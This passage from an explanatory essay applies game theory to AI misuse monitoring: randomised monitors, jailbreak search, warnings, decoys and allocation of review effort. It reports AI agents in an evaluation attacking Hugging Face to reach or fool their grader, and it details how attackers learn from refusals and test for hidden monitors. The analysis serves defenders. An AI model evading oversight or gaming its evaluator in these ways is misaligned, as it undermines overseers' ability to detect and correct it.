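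Hiding how the monitors work, however, changes the numbers in the table. An attacker who can rehearse only against a rough imitation of A may not reach 0.8. How much worse the attacker does has to be measured, and the largest relevant experiment used image classifiers.

### Evidence from image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In research on transfer attacks on images, the attacker's substitute model is called the surrogate and the real one the target. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) asked how much it helps the attacker to know whether the target's owner has defended it against such attacks.

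They ran nine attacks using 181 image models, 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. Some sort small CIFAR-10 pictures into 10 classes, and others sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000. The table shows the average percentage of images the targets got wrong. Its "defended surrogate" is the one with middling robustness.

| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
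| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

On average, attackers did better when the surrogate matched the target, though two of the weakest attacks were exceptions on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues also tried ten defended surrogates that varied widely in robustness, and the more robust ones did not reliably produce better attacks. Attackers needed to know only the kind of defence. This is a problem for a provider that publishes its general method and relies on hiding the parameters.

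They then turned the measurements into games. The defender chooses a defended or an undefended target, the attacker chooses a surrogate, and the payoff is the target's error rate. In the secret version, both choose at once, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. The transparent version is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender chooses first and the attacker sees that choice before choosing.

One of the stronger attacks, VNI-FGSM, gives these error rates on ImageNet:

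| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the Nash equilibrium, the defender uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%. In the Stackelberg game, the defender picks the defended model and the attacker uses a defended surrogate. The error rate is then 36.41%, so transparency raises it by 0.34 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the same attack gives an error rate of 29.47% in both games, because the defended model is the better choice there whatever the attacker does.

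Transparency made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, transparency left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, but their Stackelberg defender may commit only to one model or the other, not to a random choice between them. If it could announce that it uses the undefended model 21.53% of the time and keep each draw secret, the error rate would stay at 36.07%, just as publishing the 60% does no harm in the two-monitor example. They measured the harm from giving up randomisation or revealing the draw, so their results don't support hiding the probabilities.

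Keeping the choice of defence secret lowers the error rate an attacker can cause by about one point at most, which is also small compared with another effect in the same data. Earlier benchmarks had tested defended models using only undefended surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best such attack raised the error rate by 4.61 points, while the best attack with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19. An attacker therefore gains over 12 points just by guessing that the target has a defence, as anyone attacking a large AI company would.

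The advantage of matching probably carries over to misuse monitors. A disguise tuned on one language-model classifier should work better on a similar classifier than on a monitor that reads activations, and a provider can measure this by filling in its own version of the two-monitor table. The sizes of the effects are unlikely to carry over. An image attacker in these experiments could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, while someone writing to a chatbot can reword the request completely. The payoff was also an average over thousands of images, whereas a provider may care about a single success. And a provider wouldn't leave its model unmonitored one day in five to keep attackers guessing, so it would have to choose at random between monitors that are each worth running.

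The biggest difference is that the image attacker gets one attempt and no feedback, while a misuse monitor's reactions give attackers information. Fenaux and colleagues chose the single-attempt setting, reasoning that owners can keep parameters secret and limit queries.

### What a refusal tells the attacker

As in the earlier example, the provider picks monitor A with probability 0.6 and monitor B otherwise, but this time it picks at random once per customer and keeps that monitor. The attacker has two separate harmful tasks and prepares the first for A. If the provider refuses, the chance that A is running falls from 60% to 27%, since A would probably have let the request through, and the attacker prepares the second task for B. If the first task succeeds, the chance that A is running rises to 86%, and the attacker prepares the second task for A as well. Averaged over both cases, the second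 task succeeds 70% of the time instead of 56%.

The provider can get back to 56% by making a fresh draw for each task. It could also hide the verdict on the first task until the second is over, but then it has to let the flagged answer through, so the attacker completes both tasks. On average, the attacker completes 1.12 tasks with fresh draws and 1.26 with one draw and immediate refusals. Fresh draws still leave the attacker better off trying again. An attacker who makes two attempts at a single task succeeds at least once 81% of the time with fresh draws, and 86% if the monitor stays the same.

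Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a whole conversation this way. In each round the defender commits to a response (accept, reject or redirect), and the attacker sees it before writing the next prompt. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1, and any other ending gives both 0. The solution works backwards from the last round. At each point the defender picks the response with the highest payoff for itself, assuming the attacker will then reply as well as it can.

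Redirection shows why a defender needs to consider later turns. In the paper's example, a user asks the model to play an explosives-obsessed robot, and the model declines but offers a safer tip. The user then asks how the robot would explain smoke. The model's reply kept the role-play going and gave the user something to build on, whereas a flat refusal would have ended that line of questioning. However, the game has no equivalent of the false-positive cap in the monitoring experiment, so a defender who refused everything would get the best possible score, 0.

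Nobody can solve the full game, because the number of possible prompts has no practical limit. Han and Zhu instead examine the neighbourhood of a conversation *h*. Let *v*(*h*) be 1 if the conversation has produced a jailbreak and 0 if not, and let *v̄*(*h*) be the average success of nearby variations. The conversation is in a local ε-equilibrium if

*v̄*(*h*) ≤ *v*(*h*) + ε, with *v*(*h*) = 0.

Suppose the model refuses a request, but 30% of slight variations on it would succeed. The condition then holds only if ε is at least 0.3. Han and Zhu call this "fragile safety" and count a conversation as properly safe only when ε is close to zero. An attacker who learns of each refusal immediately and tries five independent variations has an 83% chance that at least one works.

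Han and Zhu compared a broad search, which spread its attempts widely, with a guided search, which used earlier results to pick promising directions. Against DeepSeek-V3, an older open-weight model, each found about 17 jailbreaks in 50 attempts. Over 200 attempts, the guided search found 79.0 on average and the broad search 54.4. Han and Zhu then added a defence that stores successful jailbreaks, simulates likely next steps, and blocks any prompt close in meaning to a known danger. Jailbreaks fell to 39.4 for the guided search and 13.3 for the broad search. Making better use of earlier results therefore helped even more against the defended model, though each figure averages only five runs with a wide spread. On Llama-3.1-70B, over 100 attempts, the defence reduced the guided search's jailbreaks only from 33.8 to 27.2. Han and Zhu did not test how often the defence blocks honest requests.

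Both searches received some feedback, so the comparison does not show what a provider would achieve by withholding all of it. More direct evidence comes from an experiment by Huang and colleagues on AI agents doing research tasks, cited in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026). In that experiment, agents that had received feedback on a caught attempt at cheating evaded the next review more often.

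### When to delay

An attacker learns less from a late ban than from an immediate refusal, but can still work out what caused it. If one of 200 requests set off the ban, the attacker can find it in about eight rounds by resending half of the remaining suspects each time and waiting to see whether another ban follows. If each round takes a week, the search takes about two months. The delay protects the provider much less against an attacker with many accounts, who can run the tests at the same time.

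When a provider delays action against an attacker, the harm depends on what the attacker obtains in the meantime. Allowing another week of bulk spam may be acceptable if it keeps a detection rule useful, but allowing another week of help with a dangerous pathogen isn't. The provider can refuse the dangerous request at once and postpone action against the account. The attacker still learns something from the refusal, but not whether the provider has connected its other requests or accounts.

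Delaying intervention does the least harm when nothing harmful has happened yet. In the simulated phishing case described earlier, a provider could have watched silently from when the email was written until the agent decided to send it, and learned what the attacker was after. The risk is that the provider misjudges how long it can wait.

### Warnings

Sometimes the provider gains by telling the attacker more. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies hospital staff who look up patient records without good reason. The hospital's system raises far more alerts than its auditors can check, and the audits come later, for instance at the end of the day. When an alert arises, the system can warn the employee that the access may be investigated and ask whether to proceed.

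For each alert the auditor commits to four probabilities that add up to 1:

| | Audit later | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | *p*₁ | *q*₁ |
| No warning | *p*₀ | *q*₀ |

The overall chance of an audit is *p*₁ + *p*₀. After a warning, it is *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *q*₁). The attacker knows these probabilities and decides whether to continue after seeing a warning.

Suppose an attacker gains 1 from an unaudited access and loses 4 from an audited one, and the auditor can check 10% of alerts. Without warnings, the attacker expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 and goes ahead. Now suppose the auditor warns on half of all alerts and audits only those with warnings, so that *p*₁ = 0.1, *q*₁ = 0.4, *p*₀ = 0 and *q*₀ = 0.5. After a warning, the chance of an audit is 20%, and the attacker expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 from continuing. If it quits when indifferent, as such models usually assume, the same number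 of audits now stops half of the attacks before they happen.

Alerts arrive one at a time, so the auditor also has to spread its budget over them. After each alert, Yan and colleagues deduct from the budget the amount an audit would use, multiplied by the probability of an audit given the signal sent. In the example, each warning uses a fifth of an audit and silence uses none, so the 50 warnings sent over 100 alerts use all 10 available audits.

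Yan and colleagues tested the method on more than 10 million real record accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which contained over 26,000 alerts. The auditor's expected payoff was consistently higher with warnings than under game-theoretic policies without them. That payoff was calculated from the model, so the test does not show that dishonest employees react to warnings as the model assumes. In 2018 the hospital introduced pop-ups for the records of celebrities and other public figures, but it did not use a game to decide when to show them.

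In this scheme, a warning stops the attacker only if the attacker believes that one warning in five leads to an audit, so the auditor should publish the probabilities and hide only which warned accesses it will check. The attacker can also learn from the absence of a warning. In the example, an employee who sees no warning knows that nobody will audit the access.

Repeated attempts are a serious problem for an AI provider that uses warnings. In the hospital game, an attacker who quits after a warning cannot try again. A chatbot user can withdraw the request and resend it, and if half of all attempts draw a warning, the user will need two tries on average to get no warning. To prevent this, the provider would have to repeat the same signal for similar requests or treat a withdrawn request as grounds for suspicion. Warnings also put off honest users. Yan and colleagues include this effect in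 the auditor's payoff, and the loss could be large for a provider whose monitor flags a thousand harmless conversations for every harmful one.

### Decoys

A honeytoken is a fake password or access key that raises an alert when someone uses it. The defender may not mind if intruders know that decoys exist, as long as they can't tell which keys are fake. A model provider could set similar bait, such as an old version of its model that seems to run without a monitor.

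Gans (2026) points out in *Calibrated Bait* that if catching intruders is valuable enough, the defender wants to add decoys until the intruder is only just willing to try a key. But that is also when the intruder has the most to gain from checking whether the key is real.

Suppose an intruder gains 1 from using a genuine key and loses 3 from using a decoy. If a fraction *d* of the keys are decoys, the expected gain from trying one at random is (1 − *d*) − 3*d* = 1 − 4*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = 25%. A perfect test for decoys that raises no alert would let the intruder use only genuine keys, for an expected gain of 1 − *d*. Up to 25% decoys, the test is therefore worth 3*d*. Above 25%, an intruder without the test would stay away and gain nothing, so the test is worth 1 − *d*. Its value peaks at 0.75 when *d* = 25%, the share of decoys the defender was aiming for.

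If testing a key lowers the intruder's payoff by more than 0.75, the defender can keep decoys at 25% of the keys. If testing lowers it by only 0.30, the defender has to cut decoys to 10% among the keys it wants the intruder to try. The intruder then has no reason to test, but the option to test has raised its expected gain from 0 to 0.6. The defender may prefer to use more than 70% decoys around its most valuable keys, so that neither using nor testing a key is worthwhile and the intruder leaves the genuine ones alone.

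Attackers can test for hidden monitoring. Gans cites Vetterl and Clayton, who in 2018 identified 7,605 decoy computer systems across the internet from their technical features. Someone could test a supposedly unmonitored model by sending a mildly suspicious request and waiting to see what happens.

Alert counts from decoys can also mislead the defender. When the share of keys that are decoys falls from 25% to 10%, so does the share of key uses that trigger an alert. A manager counting alerts might conclude that attacks had fallen by more than half, even though the intruder was using genuine keys at least as often as before.

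Gans suggested in an August 2026 newsletter post that the mere possibility of a decoy could deter AI agents, because they would be more cautious if they feared getting caught. The post was about an incident the previous month, when about 700 AI agents inside an OpenAI evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents already had answers to their tasks but believed that a grader would check how they had obtained them, and most were looking for information about the grader or access to it.

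Graber includes the idea in a formal model of that attack. If the agents' effects on one another are ignored, an agent attacks only if the probability it assigns to the grader checking exceeds η/(ψ + η), where η is the rate at which it expects detection to end its attack and ψ is the rate at which it can find a way to alter the evidence. A honeytoken works by raising η. With ψ = 1, raising η from 0.5 to 2 raises the required probability from one third to two thirds. The agents' motive is specific to that episode, since a human who wants help with a crime has no grader to fool, but misusers also weigh the risk of detection.

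Graber also explains why an uncertain tripwire may not deter attackers the way a certain one does. The model treats η as known, and a 50% chance of a strong tripwire is not equivalent to a certain tripwire of half the strength. Suppose an attack takes two days. An attacker facing a certain tripwire that catches attackers at a rate of 1 per day escapes with probability e^(−2), or 14%. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance of a tripwire with a rate of 2 per day, and otherwise none, expects to escape 51% of the time, almost entirely because there may be no tripwire.

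Graber also cautions that attackers learn. After one quiet day, the attacker in this example should lower its estimate that the tripwire exists from 50% to 12%. In the Hugging Face incident, agents could watch others attack for days without consequence, and OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert a week after activity on the agents' message board had wound down. To keep a bluff credible, the defender has to let attackers see some detections, which again gives them information.

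### Leaks, testers and false confidence

The strongest argument for secrecy is that it makes it harder for attackers to prepare, which the image experiments confirm on a small scale. The drawbacks of secrecy appear later and are harder to see.

A secret but fixed choice of monitor can leak, and it then has the same weakness as the fixed review rule in the earlier example. Against attackers who toss a coin, always running B holds the attackers' success rate to 50% before a leak but allows 80% after it. This is better than the published lottery's 56% only while the chance that the secret has leaked is below 20%. If the chance of a leak is 3% each month, this advantage lasts about seven months. A real provider would struggle to estimate the monthly chance, because attackers who learn the secret have good reason to hide that they know it.

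Secrecy also weakens outside testing. Researchers who don't know what kind of monitor they face are likely to prepare the wrong attack and report a reassuringly low success rate. Something similar happened with the image benchmarks, where testers used undefended surrogates for years and underestimated the best attacks on defended models by a factor of nearly four. A provider's own testers can make the same mistake if they see only what a customer sees. A low success rate then reflects the testers' ignorance as much as the monitor's quality, and the two can't be separated using the rate alone.

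A provider can reduce this problem by showing its monitors to selected testers in confidence, though each additional tester might leak them. A provider that relies only on choosing a monitor at random for each conversation avoids the problem. In the two-monitor example, testers could see and even publish both monitors and the 60% figure without raising the attacker's chance of success above 56%.

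## How should limited review be spread across kinds of misuse?

A provider that reviews at random still has to choose how likely each review should be. Simple algebra gives the probabilities when there are only two doors or two monitors. But a review team may face flags for malware, fraud and spam at once, and attackers don't value these equally. Police forces have a similar problem when they have more places to guard than patrols, and the Stackelberg security game is one way to solve it.

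### Targets and coverage

The defender has *K* units of protection and more than *K* targets. In misuse monitoring, the targets could be kinds of misuse and the units could be reviewers. The defender gives each target *i* a coverage probability *c*ᵢ, the chance that a unit protects it on a given day. These probabilities can add up to at most *K*. The attacker knows the probabilities but not which targets are protected that day, and attacks one target.

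An attack on target *i* gives the attacker *L*ᵢ if a unit is there and a higher amount, *H*ᵢ, if not. The attacker's expected payoff is therefore

*c*ᵢ*L*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ)*H*ᵢ.

The defender also has two payoffs for each target, one if it is attacked while covered and a lower one if it is attacked while uncovered. The defender looks for the coverage that gives it the highest expected payoff at the target the attacker chooses in response. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, call the solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. "Strong" means that an attacker who is indifferent between several targets is assumed to pick the one that is best for the defender.

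In a zero-sum game, the defender only has to make the attacker's best expected payoff, *v*, as small as possible:

minimise *v*, subject to *c*ᵢ*L*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ)*H*ᵢ ≤ *v* for every target, with each *c*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and a total of at most *K*.

### Three kinds of misuse and one review team

Suppose a provider has one review team, which can read all the flagged cases of only one kind of misuse each day and catches every attack of that kind. An attack that escapes review is worth 10 to the attacker if it involves malware, 6 if it is fraud and 4 if it is spam. If the team catches the attack, the attacker loses 2, the value of the lost account. When the team reviews a given kind with probability *c*, the attacker's expected payoff from that kind is 10 − 12*c* for malware, 6 − 8*c* for fraud and 4 − 6*c* for spam.

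The provider does best by making these three payoffs equal. If malware had a higher payoff than the others, the attacker would choose it, and the provider would gain by moving some review there. Setting each payoff to *v* gives coverage of (10 − *v*)/12 for malware, (6 − *v*)/8 for fraud and (4 − *v*)/6 for spam. These add up to 1 when *v* is 3.33, so coverage is 0.556 for malware, 0.333 for fraud and 0.111 for spam.

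| Coverage of malware, fraud, spam | Malware pays | Fraud pays | Spam pays | Attacker's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | −2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.333 each | 6 | 3.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Reviewing only malware is no better than reviewing all three kinds equally, because the attacker switches to fraud. Dividing review time in proportion to the attacker's gains (10 : 6 : 4) comes fairly close to the best plan, but spends too much time on spam.

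In practice the three kinds would also produce different numbers of flags. Suppose the provider gets 100 flags a day for malware, 300 for fraud and 600 for spam, and has time to review 100 of them. The best plan is to review about 45 of the malware flags, 55 of the fraud flags and none of the spam flags. The attacker then expects about 4.5 from either malware or fraud, so spam isn't tempting even though nobody reviews it. If the provider instead reviewed a random tenth of all flags, the attacker would expect 8.8 from malware.

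Leaving spam unreviewed makes sense only if the attacker could just as easily choose malware or fraud. An attacker who can only send spam would face no review, unless the provider includes that type of attacker in the game.

When the two sides' payoffs aren't exact opposites, the defender can also influence which target the attacker chooses. Sinha and colleagues give an example with two patrols and four targets. The best coverage guards the targets with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 0 at every target. The defender's expected loss still depends on the attacker's choice, ranging from 0.5 to 4.67. By guarding the target with the smallest loss slightly less than half the time, the defender gives the attacker a reason to choose it.

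### Airports, flights and harbours

The Los Angeles airport police have used a security game since August 2007. Their program, ARMOR, randomly chooses which inbound roads get vehicle checkpoints and which of the eight terminals get dog patrols, giving more weight to more important places. Before that, they ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed sequence that anyone could learn. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a similar program, IRIS, since 2009 to assign marshals to flights. The US Coast Guard began using a program called PROTECT to plan patrols in Boston in April 2011. New York followed in early 2012, and then Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

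It is harder to say whether these programs made anyone safer. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collected the evidence on ARMOR. In the game model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six on a uniformly random one. That comparison assumes that real attackers have the model's payoffs and act on them perfectly. In laboratory experiments, paid volunteers tried to steal treasure guarded by pirates. ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones in every condition, whether or not the volunteers could see the pirates' strategy.

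The field evidence is thinner, partly because nobody can count the attacks that ARMOR deterred. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but "not conclusive". The police had also received a bigger budget and were running several checkpoints a day instead of one, and those changes alone might explain the finds.

Economists have nevertheless put a value on the programs. von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, list these estimates:

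| Program | Cost | Median estimate of net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS (air marshals) | $1.8 million | $530 million |
| PROTECT (Coast Guard) | $0.7 million | $36 million |
| ARMOR (Los Angeles airport) | $1.1 million | $29 million |

The estimates come from the University of Southern California, where researchers also developed the programs. Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020) acknowledge in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* that the calculations for the airport and the air marshals assume rational behaviour, and that the reduction in risk is very uncertain.

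The largest benefit in the table is for the Federal Air Marshal Service, whose effectiveness the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had trouble measuring. *Aviation Security* (2017), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that TSA had no data on the air marshals' effectiveness eight years after IRIS came into use. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024) notes that by August 2024 GAO had closed a recommendation on measuring effectiveness. But a month earlier, an inspector general had reported that TSA still lacked baseline goals for measuring the marshals' daily work, according to Government Executive's *TSA hasn't assessed whether deploying air marshals to the border negatively impacts air security* (2024). These audits looked at the service as a whole, not at how IRIS schedules flights.

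An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) report in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* that the Coast Guard judged PROTECT a success in Boston. There is good evidence that game-based schedules beat uniform ones in models and laboratories, and that security agencies find them usable, but little evidence about their effect on real attackers.

### If the attacker isn't watching

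All three programs assume that attackers study the defences before attacking. Some attackers don't, and others can't observe enough to learn the probabilities. The defender then seems to face a dilemma, because the best strategy to announce may differ from the best strategy in a simultaneous game.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) proved in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the dilemma doesn't arise in many security games. If the attacker hits only one target, and any unit that can protect a group of targets can also protect just part of it, then the defender's Stackelberg coverage is also its coverage in a Nash equilibrium. The defender can therefore use the same plan whether or not the attacker is watching, provided that an attacker who isn't watching plays its equilibrium strategy.

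The earlier two-door example fits this result. Announcing the policy barely changed how often the provider watched the API, and almost all of the gain came from the attacker's choice of door.

The Los Angeles checkpoints meet the condition because each protects one place, but air marshals don't because they have to fly out and back. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a problem for a patrol that must guard two attractive targets together or not at all. If it always guards the pair, the attacker hits the one the defender most wants to protect, and the defender's payoff is −2. If it commits to guarding the pair only half the time, the attacker chooses the other target in the pair, and the defender's payoff is 9.5. But if the attacker isn't watching, the defender has no reason to leave the pair unguarded, since the attacker never chooses a target outside it. A review team that must handle two kinds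 of misuse in a single queue could face the same problem.

The result can also fail when an attacker hits several targets at once, as a misuser with many accounts might. One of Korzhyk and colleagues' games can represent a provider with one review team and three kinds of misuse, of which the attacker picks two. If the attacker picks the grave kind, the provider loses 11 without review and 10 with it, because review comes too late to prevent most of the harm. For each of the two lesser kinds the attacker picks, the provider loses 3 without review and nothing with it.

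If the attacker can see the coverage, the provider should review the grave kind two thirds of the time and each lesser kind one sixth. The attacker then attempts the lesser kinds, and the provider expects to lose 5. If the attacker can't see the coverage, reviewing the grave kind deters nobody and reduces the loss by only 1, so in equilibrium the provider spends all its review time on the lesser kinds and loses 12.5.

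A provider that doesn't know whether the attacker is watching should still use the first plan in this example. If the attacker isn't watching, that plan loses slightly more than the alternative (12.83 instead of 12.5), but if the attacker is watching, it loses only 5. Publishing the probabilities would make the smaller loss more likely.

### The proposal for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose three uses of security games in AI oversight, each at a different stage in the life of a model.

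| Use | What the attacker chooses | What the defender allocates | Difficulties they admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing training data | Which examples or human ratings to corrupt | Checks on data and on the people who rate answers | Estimating how much each corrupted example changes the model; raters who collude |
| Evaluating models | An area of use with little oversight | Human and AI reviewers | Weighing rare disasters properly; reviewers who make different kinds of mistakes |
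| Deploying models | A task that a less capable model handles | The capacity of various models | Unknown risks, open-ended tasks and payoffs that shift quickly |

The evaluation proposal is the closest to misuse monitoring, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it could continue while a model is in use. Reviewers would be assigned to each area according to how much harm a failure there could do, and would then test the model with jailbreaks and similar methods. A misuse team would face the same allocation problem, although its reviewers would read flagged conversations instead of testing the model.

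Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their auditing proposal that attackers wouldn't fully see how a company checks its data. They argue that planning for attackers who learn part of the policy is the cautious choice, and that it would probably work in milder conditions too. A theorem by Korzhyk and colleagues supports this argument for attackers with one target. It doesn't guarantee the same result for attackers with several, such as a data poisoner who corrupts a few hundred examples at once. The cautious plan had only a small disadvantage in the three-kinds game above, but the disadvantage could be larger in other games.

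The paper appeared in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a 2026 conference and contains no experiments. Kim and colleagues call for testbeds that capture how real AI systems behave. Until someone builds them, the case for the proposal rests on the theory and the record of the physical patrols.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

The payoffs for the Los Angeles airport came from sessions with security experts. To test how much errors in these payoffs might matter, Taylor and colleagues multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four, and the best schedule hardly changed. This is only limited reassurance, because in Korzhyk and colleagues' formula for units that each protect one target, the best coverage depends only on the attacker's payoffs. Errors about what attackers want are therefore more dangerous than errors in the defender's losses, which should do little damage.

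In the three-kinds example with one review team, suppose spam is really worth 8 to the attacker, not 4. The plan that gives spam a coverage of 0.111 then gives the attacker an expected payoff of 6.89 from spam. Equal coverage, which looked wasteful before, would have limited the attacker to an expected payoff of 6.

A provider that knows only that spam is worth between 4 and 8 can plan for 8. It would then cover malware 46% of the time, fraud 19% and spam 35%, and the attacker's expected payoff would be at most 4.49 whatever spam's true value. If the true value is 4, the provider would do about 1.15 worse than under the best plan for that value.

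Sinha and colleagues describe several methods of this cautious kind, as well as a way to learn an attacker's payoffs by varying coverage and watching where the attacker goes. A provider would struggle to learn payoffs this way because it sees only the attacks it catches. Trial and error would also be too dangerous a way to learn how much someone wants help with a biological weapon.

### Reviewers who miss things

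Coverage in a security game normally has a fixed effect on an attack. In misuse monitoring, a reviewer can read a harmful conversation without recognising it as harmful, and reviewers never see conversations that the monitor didn't flag. If the monitor's recall for some kind of attack is *R*, coverage *c* is the share of flagged conversations that reviewers read, and reviewers recognise a share *q* of the attacks they read, then they catch *c* × *R* × *q* of all attacks of that kind.

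Suppose *R* × *q* is one half for malware and 1 for fraud and spam. If the provider keeps its original plan, the attacker now expects to gain 6.67 from malware. The best plan shifts to spending 86% of review time on malware, 14% on fraud and none on spam, which lowers the attacker's expected gain to 4.86. The provider should spend more time on malware because its reviews there are less effective.

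This works only up to a point. If *R* × *q* for malware falls below one third, an attacker's expected gain from malware is more than 6 even when the team reviews every malware flag. That is more than the attacker could gain from fraud or spam, so only better detection helps, and hiring more reviewers does not.

Since attackers also choose their disguises, a value of *R* measured on last month's attacks may be much too high for next month's.

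### Misuse without a fixed list

An attacker at Los Angeles airport has only eight terminals to choose from, but someone misusing a model can always find another way to word a request. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model this as a counting problem in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*.

An attacker has an intent, drawn from a list with fixed probabilities, and hides it by combining *k* "skills", which are techniques for disguising a request. With *n* skills available, the number of combinations is

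*N* = *n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!).

The defender divides a total effort *B*, no larger than *N*, among all pairs of an intent and a combination. The effort it puts into a pair, up to 1, is its chance of catching that pair. For each intent, the attacker uses the combination that the defender is least likely to catch.

Effort on an intent is therefore useful only if the defender spreads it evenly over all *N* combinations, since the attacker will find any weak spot. Putting the whole budget into one intent catches that intent with probability *B*/*N*. The defender gains most by choosing the commonest intent, which has probability *p*, so the attacker's overall success rate is

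1 − *pB*/*N*.

In their simulations, Wu and colleagues use 30 skills, six intents and a budget of 10. If the intents are equally common, which is the worst case for the defender, the formula gives these results:

| Skills combined | Combinations | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 435 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 4,060 | 99.96% |

The defender in this model protects one intent and ignores the other five. That would be a mistake in an ordinary security game, because the attacker would notice and switch to an unprotected intent. Letting the attacker also choose the intent here wouldn't change the figures in the table, because the defender would have to spread its effort over all six intents and would catch each attack with probability *B*/(6*N*), the same overall rate as before.

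The result depends most on the assumption that catching one combination doesn't help with catching any other, but real monitors generalise at least somewhat. Suppose that effort against one pair of skills works half as well against every pair that shares a skill with it. Each pair shares a skill with 56 others, so each unit of effort has 29 times the effect. The defender would then catch the most common intent 67% of the time instead of 2.3%. The figure of one half is invented, but the example shows that the number of disguises alone is a poor guide to how well a monitor will do. That number might not matter at all for a monitor that recognises a harmful answer however the request is worded.

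Wu and colleagues relax the assumption too, in an extended version of the game where defences partly carry over. They also assume that each extra skill makes the model's answer less useful to the attacker, who has to extract the useful part from the disguise. The attacker then does best with a limited number of skills, so Wu and colleagues advise defenders to concentrate on moderately complex disguises.

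They also propose misleading the attacker about which combination is weakest, for example by accepting a harmful request and returning a useless answer. If the attacker is deceived, the defender needs to guard only one combination per intent, so a budget of six would stop all six intents, however many combinations exist. This works only as long as the attacker believes the answer is useful, and an attacker who tries to use it may soon discover that it isn't.

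The counting problem is a reason to define targets by the harm they do and rely on the monitor to recognize each harm however the request is worded, since a usage policy contains far fewer kinds of harm than there are ways to word a request. The list of harms can still be incomplete. Suppose the example with perfect detection has a fourth kind of misuse, worth 5 to the attacker, that the provider hasn't thought of. The attacker gets the full 5, whereas a provider that knew about it could have held the attacker to 3.79 with the same review team.

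Reading random conversations that the monitor hasn't flagged is unlikely to reveal the missing kind of misuse. If it occurs ten times in a million conversations, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

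## When do inspections and bans deter misuse?

In most of the games so far, the attacker always attacks and chooses only where or how. A real attacker can also decide that misuse isn't worth the risk, and a provider would rather prevent an attack than catch one. The inspection game adds the option of not attacking. Melvin Dresher used an early version in 1962 to study arms-control inspections.

A customer can misuse the model or refrain, and the provider can inspect the session or not. We assume for now that an inspection always detects misuse. An attacker gains *g* if the provider doesn't inspect. If the provider does inspect, it blocks the attacker and bans the account, and the attacker loses *f*.

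Let *g* be 5 and *f* be 20. An inspection costs the provider 1. Misuse causes harm of 50 if the provider misses it and 10 if the provider catches it, because some harm happens before the block.

| Attacker's payoff, provider's payoff | Provider inspects | Provider doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker misuses the model | −20, −11 | 5, −50 |
| Attacker refrains | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the provider always inspects, the attacker refrains. The provider can then save money by not inspecting, but if it does, the attacker returns. In the Nash equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random.

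If the provider inspects with probability *p*, misuse gives the attacker (1 − *p*)*g* − *pf* on average. This is zero when

*p* = *g*/(*g* + *f*),

which is 20% here. The attacker, in turn, misuses the model just often enough to make the provider indifferent. If it does so with probability *m*, inspecting costs the provider 1 + 10*m* and not inspecting costs 50*m*. The two are equal when *m* is 2.5%, and the provider's expected cost is then 1.25 per session.

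### The paradox of penalties

Suppose the provider doubles the attacker's loss to 40, perhaps by also keeping any prepaid credit. The equilibrium inspection rate falls to 11%, but misuse stays at 2.5% and the provider's cost stays at 1.25. If misuse became rarer, inspections would no longer be worth their cost, so the provider would inspect less until misuse was as attractive as before. Cheaper inspections would reduce misuse, to 1.25% if an inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1.

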